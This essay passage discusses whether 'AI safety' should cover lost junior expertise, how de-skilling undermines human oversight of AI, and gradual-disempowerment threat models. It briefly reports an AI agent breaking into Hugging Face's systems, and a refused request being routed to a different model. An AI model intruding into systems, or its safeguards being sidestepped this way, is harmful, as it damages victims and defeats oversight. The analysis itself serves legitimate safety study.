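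Vertical creep has since brought in milder effects on mental wellbeing, such as anxiety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. Horizontal creep has brought in injustices that affect whole groups, as well as existential risk. From an engineer's point of view, then, extinction was also a new topic, which weakens the objection that AI safety should not take on new topics because it was always about extinction. The harm from missing trainees would also enter by horizontal creep. Fearnley and Habli note that a discussion paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had already listed disruption to labour markets under societal harms. In medicine, the harm could even fall within the concept's original core, since a shortage of trained doctors would eventually damage health, though only through a long chain of causes.

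Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Fearnley and Habli compare AI safety with an older engineering discipline, so some of what they call creep is a difference between two communities that use the word "safety" differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from the phrase "AI safety" and find that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase.

Fearnley and Habli see two gains from the expansion. Risk managers consider more risks and how those risks combine. Developers must also be more explicit in their safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The vendor of the contract software might write that it had tested for misread clauses and leaked documents but had not considered the training of lawyers, so a professional regulator would at least know about the gap.

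The resulting problems are quarrels within the field, uncertainty about who is responsible for what, and a risk that companies present general improvements in a model as progress on safety. In the law firm example, a vendor could advertise more accurate contract review as a gain in safety, even though it would give firms another reason not to hire trainees. Fearnley and Habli warn that the word "safety" will stop being useful if everything becomes a safety issue, but they also think the old engineering definition may miss many real harms.

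### What a safety assessment can test

In the draft paper *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns, Habli and colleagues (2025) argue that safety assessments should cover psychological as well as physical harm, but not systemic harm. Systemic harms are indirect and slow, and they depend on political decisions and economic structures outside the AI system, so an assessor cannot find them by testing a model's outputs. They would treat economic harms as a matter for "ethical AI" rather than "safe AI".

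The proposal would divide the harms to skill in a strange way. Fearnley and colleagues include "cognitive atrophy" among the psychological harms to assess, so safety might cover a partner whose judgement declined through overuse of AI, but it would not cover the graduate whom the firm never hired. They also discuss Dora, an AI system that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner, which Fearnley and colleagues count as a psychological harm. But novices can also begin to practise on easy cases, and under the proposal the loss of that practice would count only as an ethical concern.

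Their practical objection is still a good one, but it shows only that a product test is the wrong tool, not that researchers in the field should ignore the question. Fearnley and colleagues also mention that safety assessments once left out environmental damage and that working with outside specialists helped add it, so the limits of today's methods need not be permanent.

The Columbia Convening, a 2024 meeting of more than 45 AI experts, ran into the same limit. Its proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), define safety broadly, as the absence of harm to people or the environment from what a system does. The paper criticises safety debates for concentrating on users and neglecting other people whose lives AI affects. Yet it leaves out AI's effects on work and education, which it calls vital, because it covers tools that developers can build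 into an AI system. Such tools, including content filters, cannot make a law firm hire people. The paper compares the problem to asking whether air pollution is a matter of car safety, which depends on the system and surroundings one has in mind.

### The case for a wide meaning

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in the *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued that the technical research then setting the agenda could not deal with the dangers of AI alone. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson led the White House's work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They argued that, without checks, companies and governments use advanced technology to gain power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, so making AI safe includes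 protecting those values.

Lazar made the case again that November at a meeting that brought together safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability, as recorded in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) urged policymakers to look at bureaucracy, human labour and power as well as the technology.

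The law firm example supports Lazar and Nelson's sociotechnical method. Predicting the end of traineeships requires knowing how firms bill clients and why they fear losing the staff they train, as well as what the software does. But the method does not require a wide definition of safety. Someone who cared only about extinction could also use it to study how competition leads companies to skip tests. To justify the wide definition, Lazar and Nelson also need their claim that safety includes protecting justice and democracy, and a reader can accept the method without accepting that claim.

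The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a more practical argument before the 2023 summit. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the institute asked the government for an "expansive" definition of safety, since AI causes many kinds of harm as it spreads through society. Elsewhere it pointed out that "AI safety" was not an established term, and suggested grouping harms into accidents, misuse, supply-chain harms and structural harms. The law firm's case would belong in the last group. The government was about to spend money and political attention on safety, and whatever the definition left out would get less of both.

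Deepak P. (2024) warns in *AI Safety* that, under a narrow safety label, software could pass every safety test and still do structural harm, such as setting unsustainably low wages for gig workers, while the certificate gave it a "veneer of safety". The contract software could likewise carry a safety label while the profession stopped training people. A label that stated exactly what the tests covered would solve part of this problem without changing the definition of safety. People already understand that a car's crash-test rating doesn't cover its emissions.

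Even a wide definition of safety does not satisfy everyone who worries about present harms. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, said during the summit that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to communities and institutions. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) noted that many people applauded the speech, but was uneasy that even it tied policy so firmly to the idea of safe AI.

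### The case against, and the replies

Both papers from York quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, as an opponent of a broad meaning of "safety". His full comment, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), is more mixed. He said that the summit's declaration stretched "safety" from catastrophes and threats to life and limb to "pretty much all values under the sun", but then hoped that this was a tacit admission that the focus on existential risk had been too restrictive.

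He objected to the declaration's disorder. Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024) quotes him as calling it "a highly unstructured list of concerns". The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* uses the same phrase and explains that the declaration lists privacy beside human rights, although privacy is a human right, and lists human oversight among values, although oversight is a process. The article also says that unemployment caused by AI gets too little attention compared with extinction. It warns that the word "safety" makes regulation look like a technical task for experts, when everyone affected should have a say. This matters in the law firm example because whether clients, graduates or taxpayers should pay for training is a political choice.

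Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the charge of disorder well, because their definition ranks every item on the list by the harm that work on it would prevent. It is also narrower than the declaration, since it leaves out research on legitimate power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on AI that helps people flourish. The definition does less to answer the democratic worry. Someone still has to decide how many lost careers are as bad as one leaked medical record, and safety researchers have no special authority to do so.

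A wide definition may also change little in practice. Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the same Oxford page as Tasioulas, complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism. Both descriptions can be right, because the declaration's wording was wide but the summit's agenda was narrow. Deepak P. likewise found hardly any practical steps towards the social goals that governments mentioned in their safety documents.

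Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, more clearly opposes a wide meaning. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), he compares AI safety with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine OSHA also having to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs, check every product and cut carbon emissions. (The York papers misquote "retraining" as "retaining".) He argues that no agency or profession could do all of that, so one term should not cover it all.

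Albergotti's premise is right, but it supports a conclusion about how agencies should divide their work, not about what "safety" should mean. OSHA is part of the Department of Labor, which has a separate office for retraining, and both offices help protect workers. AI safety could be divided in the same way, with one body testing whether models can help with bioweapons and another tracking junior hiring. The comparison is a reason not to give both jobs to the same staff. This mattered when Albergotti wrote, because the new American AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to workforce skills.

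Albergotti also thinks a broad label puts urgent work at political risk. If one term covers both preventing bioweapons and making AI-generated pictures ethnically diverse, people who dislike the diversity work may turn against the bioweapons work too. Eliezer Yudkowsky told him that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different problems and need different names. Yudkowsky also suspected that some bias researchers wanted to broaden the term to stop work on preventing extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on existential risk, asked people to name their specific concern.

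Nelson replied in the same article that the term had always covered a mixture of issues, and that it was the British government that was changing it by narrowing it to future advanced systems. She added that concerns such as worker surveillance have some support in both American parties. Her account conflicts with that of Albergotti, who writes that for most of the previous decade a small group used the term for catastrophic risks, but past usage doesn't settle what the term should mean now.

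Later events give Albergotti's prediction some support. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign an international declaration that called for open, inclusive and ethical AI, and both began to treat safety mainly as a matter of security, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025). Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But concern about weapons and cyberattacks survived under the new name, while the social topics were at risk of being dropped. A broad label may therefore have been more dangerous for the social topics than for the security work it was expected to dilute, though two governments' decisions are weak evidence for either view.

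Whether research on the missing trainees would dilute safety work depends on which resources are scarce. The research needs economists and payroll data, so it would take few people or computers away from research on controlling advanced models. It would compete with safety work for grants if the budget were fixed, and for a minister's time in any case. The label "AI safety and skills" would meet Aguirre's request for precision, but it would not determine how much money the research gets.

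### What depends on the word

Funding often depends on whether work is labelled "safety". Lazar and Nelson noted that Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models while companies were cutting teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety funders to accept proposals that don't mention catastrophes. An economist who studies trainee lawyers could then apply without discussing extinction, but would have to persuade reviewers who may know little about apprenticeships.

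The label also affects whose knowledge counts and who takes part in the discussion. Mari Sako, an Oxford academic who studies how AI affects the professions, was struck that professional associations had no explicit part in the 2023 summit, although they set norms for people who build and use AI. These are the bodies that matter most for the law firm, because some of them decide how a person qualifies. The organisers of the AI Fringe (2023), a series of events around the summit, tried to include people and topics beyond the summit's focus on the most advanced systems, but these events were separate from the summit itself.

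How a law defines "safety" can determine who has which duties. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, contrasts the American *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which treats discrimination and bias as safety problems, with SB 1047, a Californian bill about catastrophic harm from very powerful models that the governor later vetoed. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute has asked the government to settle who defines "safe AI" before it legislates (MLex, *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says*, 2025).

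Even a wide definition of safety would not necessarily put a duty on the law firm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends that organisations which use AI assess the risks of their own uses, not systemic risks. That seems fair to the partners, who can check whether the software misreads contracts but cannot know how many trainees their rivals will hire. Someone else would have to watch the whole profession, and a statute would have to define harm in a way that covers this one. Britain's Online Safety Act, which Fearnley and colleagues offer as a model for including psychological harm, defines harm as "physical or psychological", which may not cover what happens to a graduate who never gets a traineeship.

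## How lost expertise could weaken human oversight of AI

Someone who reserves the word "safety" for catastrophes may still have a reason to care if fewer people are trained. Human oversight means people checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does, and it requires people who can tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. They learned this mostly by doing the work themselves. If AI does that work, fewer people gain the skill, and the AI's remaining errors become harder to catch. On this argument, losing the skill pipeline would matter even if every graduate found an equally good job elsewhere.

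### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider the operator unreliable, but they still leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and ask him to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Handling a failure takes more skill than normal operation, and he has had less practice because the machine usually runs the plant. An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect, and then cannot tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own adjustment.

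Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves if they don't use it, and they acquire it only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge therefore doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

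Her central point is that reliability makes this worse. An operator gets plenty of practice if alarms go off all day, but none if the system almost never fails. The most successful systems may therefore need the most investment in training. Suppose a lawyer checks twenty AI summaries of contracts a day. If one in ten is wrong, she sees two errors a day. If one in a thousand is wrong, she sees about five a year, and may forget what to look for. The model by Singh and colleagues likewise implies that as the AI fails less often, people need to do a larger share of the work to keep their skills.

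Watching more closely is not much of a solution. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can be used to detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

A less skilled checker does not necessarily make mistakes more likely to reach clients, because the AI may also make fewer errors. If the AI gets one summary in ten wrong and the lawyer checking its work catches 90% of the errors, one summary in a hundred reaches the client with a mistake. If the AI gets one in a thousand wrong and the lawyer catches none of the errors, one summary in a thousand reaches the client with a mistake. The second case is better for clients unless the remaining errors are much more serious or many of them come at once.

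### What airlines learned about flying by hand

Airlines have dealt with lost expertise for decades. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still handle the controls but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away various automatic systems. The pilots still steered fairly well, but when they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing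 without a significant error.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. The pilots found it easier to notice a fault than to identify it and act in time. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 said something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 followed the readings until the stall warning went off.

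The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it cannot show how much of the weakness automation caused. The more often pilots' thoughts wandered, the more navigation errors they made. This could mean that keeping track of what the automation does preserves skill, or that inattentive pilots navigate badly.

Some skills may also fade faster than others. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared pilots who were flying regularly with pilots who had been away for up to two years. Knowledge of how the automated systems work seemed to decay more than other knowledge, which could make those systems harder to supervise. But each group had only eight pilots, and time away did not explain all the differences.

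After an analysis of flight data found more manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. A binding rule followed that year, and airlines had until 2019 to comply. The current text in eCFR's *Pilots* requires airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres in an advanced simulator every two years. These include recovering from a stall and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, a situation most of Casner's pilots failed to handle.

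The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) goes further, but airlines don't have to follow it. It recommends manual flying on ordinary flights, occasionally from start to finish, and advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises in advance, so passing them may not show how skilled a pilot is. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, is more cautious. It acknowledges that automation has made flying safer overall, asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise on commercial flights, and concludes that the problem does not justify a binding directive.

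This precedent is fairly reassuring about experts who already have a skill, since airlines can keep the benefits of automation and pay for some practice. Most professions would find this harder because they have no regulator that makes every member return to a simulator. Aviation also offers little evidence about people who never had the skill. All 16 pilots in Casner's study had considerable training in flying by hand early in their careers, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots get less of this training.

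### Trainee doctors and security testers

Many trainee doctors use AI before anyone has taught them to check it. *AI as Teammate* cites a 2026 survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees used AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, while 97.1% had received no formal instruction in it. The paper also cites an experiment in which medical students made less accurate diagnoses when they saw misleading explanations from an AI than when they saw no explanation. Their confidence no longer matched how often they were right, so they could not have known when to ask for help.

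Most medical students will improve if they get enough supervised practice, so the experiment mainly shows what oversight would be like if they did not. *AI as Teammate* describes a second-year resident who struggled to explain the reasoning in a flawless note that AI had written. A supervisor who read only the note could not have told whether the resident understood it.

Cybersecurity is closer to the harms that a narrow definition of safety covers, because attackers can use AI agents to break into important systems. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) examines penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. Beginners learn by running basic scans, sorting reported problems and reading logs. AI agents can increasingly do this work, and in 2025 some research prototypes matched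 junior testers. Happe and colleagues fear this could leave testers who can run powerful agents but don't understand the underlying systems well enough to notice an agent's mistakes or refuse its destructive proposals.

They have no data on whether this is happening, but they show that AI can increase the demand for expert judgement. The volunteers who maintain cURL, a networking tool used on billions of devices, used to find that about 15% of the security reports they received were valid. In 2025 AI-generated reports flooded in, and the valid share fell to 5%. Later the reports improved so much that the maintainers spent hours a day on good ones. Someone who understood the code had to read both the bad reports and the good ones, although the maintainers also began to use AI tools.

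### Experts who stop checking and novices who never learned

A senior security tester may miss that an agent's plan would delete the client's backups because they approve it without reading it. A junior may miss the same problem even after reading every line, and that failure needs a different remedy.

The senior tester may still have the skill. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. More time and clearer personal responsibility may help such people more than another training course. A lapse of attention could also explain why Polish doctors' detection rates fell after their clinics introduced AI. Experts have gaps in their knowledge too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026)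 gives the example of an experienced programmer who relies too heavily on an agent in an unfamiliar programming language.

The junior tester has no earlier skill to recover, and learning it could take years. This problem is also easier to miss, because most people who oversee AI today learned their profession before AI could do much of it. A test of human oversight in 2026 therefore mostly measures people with that older training. Good results would provide little evidence about oversight in 2040, when many of those people will have retired.

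### Whether overseers must have done the junior work

The argument depends on skilled people catching AI's errors, which is often doubtful. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, reviewed 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, he concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight required of them, and that such policies can create a false sense of security. Bainbridge saw a similar difficulty. A plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether those decisions are good.

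If Green is right, a shortage of experts would often remove a protection that barely worked. But oversight did work at cURL, where the maintainers rejected the great majority of reports in 2025. They could check each claim against the code, and they took the time to do so. Expertise seems to help most where people have time to check and something to check against, so training more lawyers will not help much if each has thirty seconds to review a contract.

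It is also unclear whether overseers need years in a junior job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people need robust knowledge of a field before they can step in when automation fails, and that users who delegate the work may never acquire it. This is plausible, but it does not show that they must acquire it through junior work. Trainee lawyers read thousands of contracts partly because clients paid for it, and nobody has shown that they learned much from the later ones.

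*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* distinguishes judgement (knowing what to aim for and what counts as success) from the skill of evaluating output. The skill of evaluating output seems more likely to fade without practice. A law partner might still judge well whether a client should accept a risky clause, but would need to know contracts to see that the AI has misread it.

Some of the skills overseers need were never part of junior work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that overseers increasingly have to understand how AI models behave and what kinds of errors the models make. In software, *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) suggests that expertise may shift towards judging a program's overall design and deciding when to intervene. One programmer described a project in which AI-generated changes piled up for months without enough review. By the time anyone noticed the design problems,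 the team had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it. Finding such problems takes experience, and it is unclear how beginners will get it.

A modest version of the assumption therefore seems right. People need a lot of practice, with feedback, at the kind of work they will check. It is much less certain that this practice has to be paid junior work.

### Simulators, practice without AI, and AI reviewers

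Simulation is the most obvious substitute. Trainers can present a rare error as often as they like, and simulating a contract costs far less than simulating an aircraft. A law school could plant mistakes in AI summaries of old contracts, and students could find more errors in a month than the lawyer with the reliable AI would see in years.

Nobody can plant an error they have not thought of. Bainbridge made this point about unknown faults, and concluded that simulators should teach general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. Casner's results somewhat support her. Pilots whose airline training had at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better in the three failures than pilots whose training had not, perhaps because that training repeated a few familiar faults. The FAA now recommends that airlines include surprises in training.

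Experts can also do some of the real work themselves. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. *AI as Teammate* proposes that medical trainees do some tasks only with human experts, either because the tasks call for ethical or personal judgement or because the trainee would lose too much learning by leaving them to AI. Bengio and colleagues note that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so rules that make them work without it take effort to maintain and give up some of the benefit. However, some people want to keep their skills. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

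A third possibility is that a second AI system helps with the checking, perhaps by flagging suspicious passages so that the lawyer has fifty pages to read instead of five thousand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* accepts that such help can amplify oversight but says that nobody has shown it can do so indefinitely. The lawyer would still need to know whether the second system had missed something, and she would get even less practice.

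AI can sometimes replace the human fallback too. Happe and colleagues describe a case in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, its preferred model refused to help because of its safeguards against hacking, so the company used another model as the backup. This worked because the refusal was obvious, whereas a confident wrong answer would not prompt anyone to look for a replacement.

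### How many experts oversight needs

Even if every overseer must be an expert, a profession may need far fewer experts than it has now. In the earlier example, a profession admits 100 people a year and has 3,000 experts, who each work for thirty years after qualifying. If AI did the routine work and oversight took a quarter of the experts' present time, 750 experts would be enough, and 25 new entrants a year could maintain that number. Hiring could therefore fall from 100 to 80 a year without threatening oversight, but a fall to ten would threaten it.

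The answer changes if the experts also have to do the work when the AI is unavailable, because 750 people cannot do the work of 3,000. A profession would then need either a large reserve or a way to postpone most of its work. Law firms could delay many mergers for a week, but hospitals could not delay treating emergency patients. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that earlier research leaves open how much human checking capacity an organisation needs when an automated check fails, how long that capacity lasts, and how long it takes to rebuild. The paper also notes that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy certain AI systems to assign oversight to competent people, but does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

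Having only a few experts is also a risk in itself. Rohde argues that after replacing junior staff, a firm still depends on people, but on the more experienced ones. If only four people at a firm could spot a serious error, losing three could leave nobody able to train their successors, whereas a firm with forty could lose three without much trouble.

### Which experts matter for catastrophes

Under a narrow definition of safety, this argument applies to only some occupations. A misread contract can ruin a merger, but it is hard to see how it could cause a catastrophe. The definition more plausibly covers skill loss among people who defend power grids against hackers or develop advanced AI.

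*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) considers how AI companies might employ fewer human researchers as AI does more of their research, and how those who remained might lose the detailed understanding of code and systems that they need to find errors. If researchers used the time they saved to make AI more capable, there would also be more to oversee. A missed error could then let a dangerous system through, which is a safety problem under even the narrowest definition. The paper presents these effects as possibilities to measure, not as findings.

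Weaker judgement in many occupations could add up until it damages whole institutions. Bengio and colleagues call this highly speculative and say that researchers lack methods for detecting such effects.

That judgement of the institutional claim seems fair, but the earlier steps in the argument are easier to test, and aviation provides a model. A hospital or a security firm could regularly give its staff AI outputs with planted errors, including some of a new kind, and record how many they find. If people who trained with AI from the start found fewer errors than equally experienced colleagues who trained without it, that would be direct evidence that a weaker skill pipeline weakens oversight.

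## How the loss of human work could become a lasting loss of influence

People who stop doing a job may lose influence as well as the ability to check the work. Employers and governments need workers, which gives workers some influence over both. If AI made most human work unnecessary, people could lose that influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Some researchers argue that the loss could become permanent, which would make it an existential risk.

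### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument in detail. Its hypothesis is that humans could lose influence over their institutions step by step as AI replaces their work and participation. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

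People can buy coffee because others earn a living growing, shipping and brewing it, and they can pay for it because they do useful work themselves. By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did the work, workers would lose most of that income unless governments redistributed it, and firms would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

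A firm that kept people in charge would lose business to rivals if AI made better and faster decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. The law firm that stopped hiring trainees fits this step most closely. If it stops training lawyers now because it expects AI to do their work in ten years, it will have few lawyers by then and will need the AI.

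States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and motivated armies gave governments a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might behave the same way. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a population can revolt as a last resort. Automated security forces would weaken both limits on a government's power.

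Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could outlast its human followers.

### How the losses could reinforce one another

A government could respond to job losses by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government depended less on them. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might also fall behind countries that didn't.

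Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper treats even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. That is partly a value judgement, and someone who cares mainly about living standards might accept that outcome.

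### Enfeeblement and accumulative risk

Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on whether institutions need people, while earlier writing on "enfeeblement" was about whether people could still manage without AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used the term for humans becoming physically or mentally weaker because of AI's assistance or interference, for example when machines do most of the work. It warned that weaker decision-makers might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations, and proposed tracking abilities such as numeracy and attention span to detect any decline.

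*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) puts more weight on the loss of knowledge. It describes people handing over so many important functions that know-how erodes, until humanity can no longer govern itself and depends completely on machines. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that this could happen even if society provided for everyone who lost a job, because people would have little reason to learn skills that AI had made unnecessary. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the process could reinforce itself, since people who rely on AI for advice may lose the ability to recognise bad advice.

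The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared enfeebled humans to passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) argues that the passengers would not only forget how to run the ship but also become worse at working out what matters to them and acting on it together. If so, teaching everyone the lost skills would solve only part of the problem.

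In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes a third route, in which many smaller disruptions could weaken society until some event triggered a collapse from which it could not recover. She calls this an accumulative risk. Most writing on existential risk from AI is about what she calls decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system.

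She illustrates this with an invented scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. Fake videos and mass surveillance have destroyed trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into war. Job losses help make this society fragile, but they don't cause the collapse alone.

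Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains how a collapse could become global, but it does less to explain why nobody could rebuild afterwards.

A case can fit one of the three accounts without fitting the others. A country full of excellent lawyers could be disempowered in Kulveit's sense if nobody needed their work. People who still had money and the vote could be enfeebled if they no longer understood the choices before them. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a sudden breakdown, which neither of the others requires. A broken skill pipeline fits enfeeblement best, since it directly reduces what people know how to do.

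### When a loss becomes irreversible

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Legal authority alone is not meaningful influence. A parliament may have the right to switch off an AI system, but it can hardly use that right if hospitals and power stations would stop working without the system.

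The law firm's profession could end up in three quite different situations:

- **A painful transition.** The profession runs short of experienced lawyers in the late 2030s. Pay rises, firms reopen traineeships, and after ten or twenty bad years the shortage ends.
- **A permanent but tolerable change.** AI does most legal work and the profession stays small for good. Society could train more lawyers if it wanted to, but it has no need to.
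- **An irreversible loss.** People want to take back control of the courts from AI systems, but they no longer have the knowledge, money or political power to do it, and cannot regain them.

Lost expertise alone will rarely lead to an irreversible loss. Suppose a profession shrinks from 3,000 experts to 100, and each remaining expert can train two novices every ten years. Ignoring retirements, it would have 300 experts after ten years, 900 after twenty and 2,700 after thirty. People would struggle to get the profession's services in the meantime, but it would recover. Rohde uses the term "capability debt" for the skill, review capacity and apprenticeships that a firm runs down to keep its output up. The term fits because a firm can usually rebuild what it has run down, although waiting makes this more expensive. The loss would become permanent only if something stopped people from rebuilding.

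### From fewer junior jobs to a permanent loss

Getting from today's hiring figures to a permanent loss of influence takes several further premises, and the evidence gets thinner with each step.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI reduces junior hiring | Good evidence of a decline in some white-collar occupations, but AI's share of it is uncertain |
| The missing juniors do not learn the work elsewhere, so fewer people have expert skills | Short experiments on learning, but no study yet of whole careers |
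| AI takes over most senior work too, and new jobs do not make up for it | Forecasts and economic models |
| Institutions that need people less also serve them less | Indirect evidence from history, including rentier states |
| Losses in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another faster than people can correct them | Single examples, such as tobacco lobbying |
| Votes, ownership and redistribution fail to preserve people's influence | Arguments and historical analogies |
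| People can never reverse the loss | None |

The early premises also fit together imperfectly. A shortage of experts is harmful because society still needs them, and it would give the remaining lawyers more bargaining power. In Kulveit's argument, people lose influence because AI can do the work and society no longer needs them. The missing trainees are therefore not simply an early, mild case of gradual disempowerment. The shortage could still lead to disempowerment if it pushed firms to hand senior legal work to AI sooner.

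*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter path, based on one scenario of an economy dominated by AI, in which widespread use of AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to live. Skill plays little part in this scenario. Because the harm depends on how society uses AI, the paper concludes that much of the response would have to involve managing that use and meeting people's basic needs.

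Lost skill matters more in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which describes a hypothetical government around 2049, after AI has matched human abilities. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. With less practice, people become less capable, until they can no longer challenge the AI's decisions. The paper presents each step as leading to the next, but a country could break the chain, for example by keeping a well-trained group of auditors and judges even if most officials had lost their skills.

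*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots today, suggests an earlier stage, in which people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they have to compete with independent AI agents. If those teams worked more efficiently but their output reflected human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still had jobs, and employment figures would not show the change.

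### Slow adoption and new work

Many critics doubt that AI will make human work unnecessary. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. A new capability affects jobs only after someone builds useful products with it and companies reorganise their work around them. Automated tasks also become cheap, so people move to tasks AI cannot yet do.

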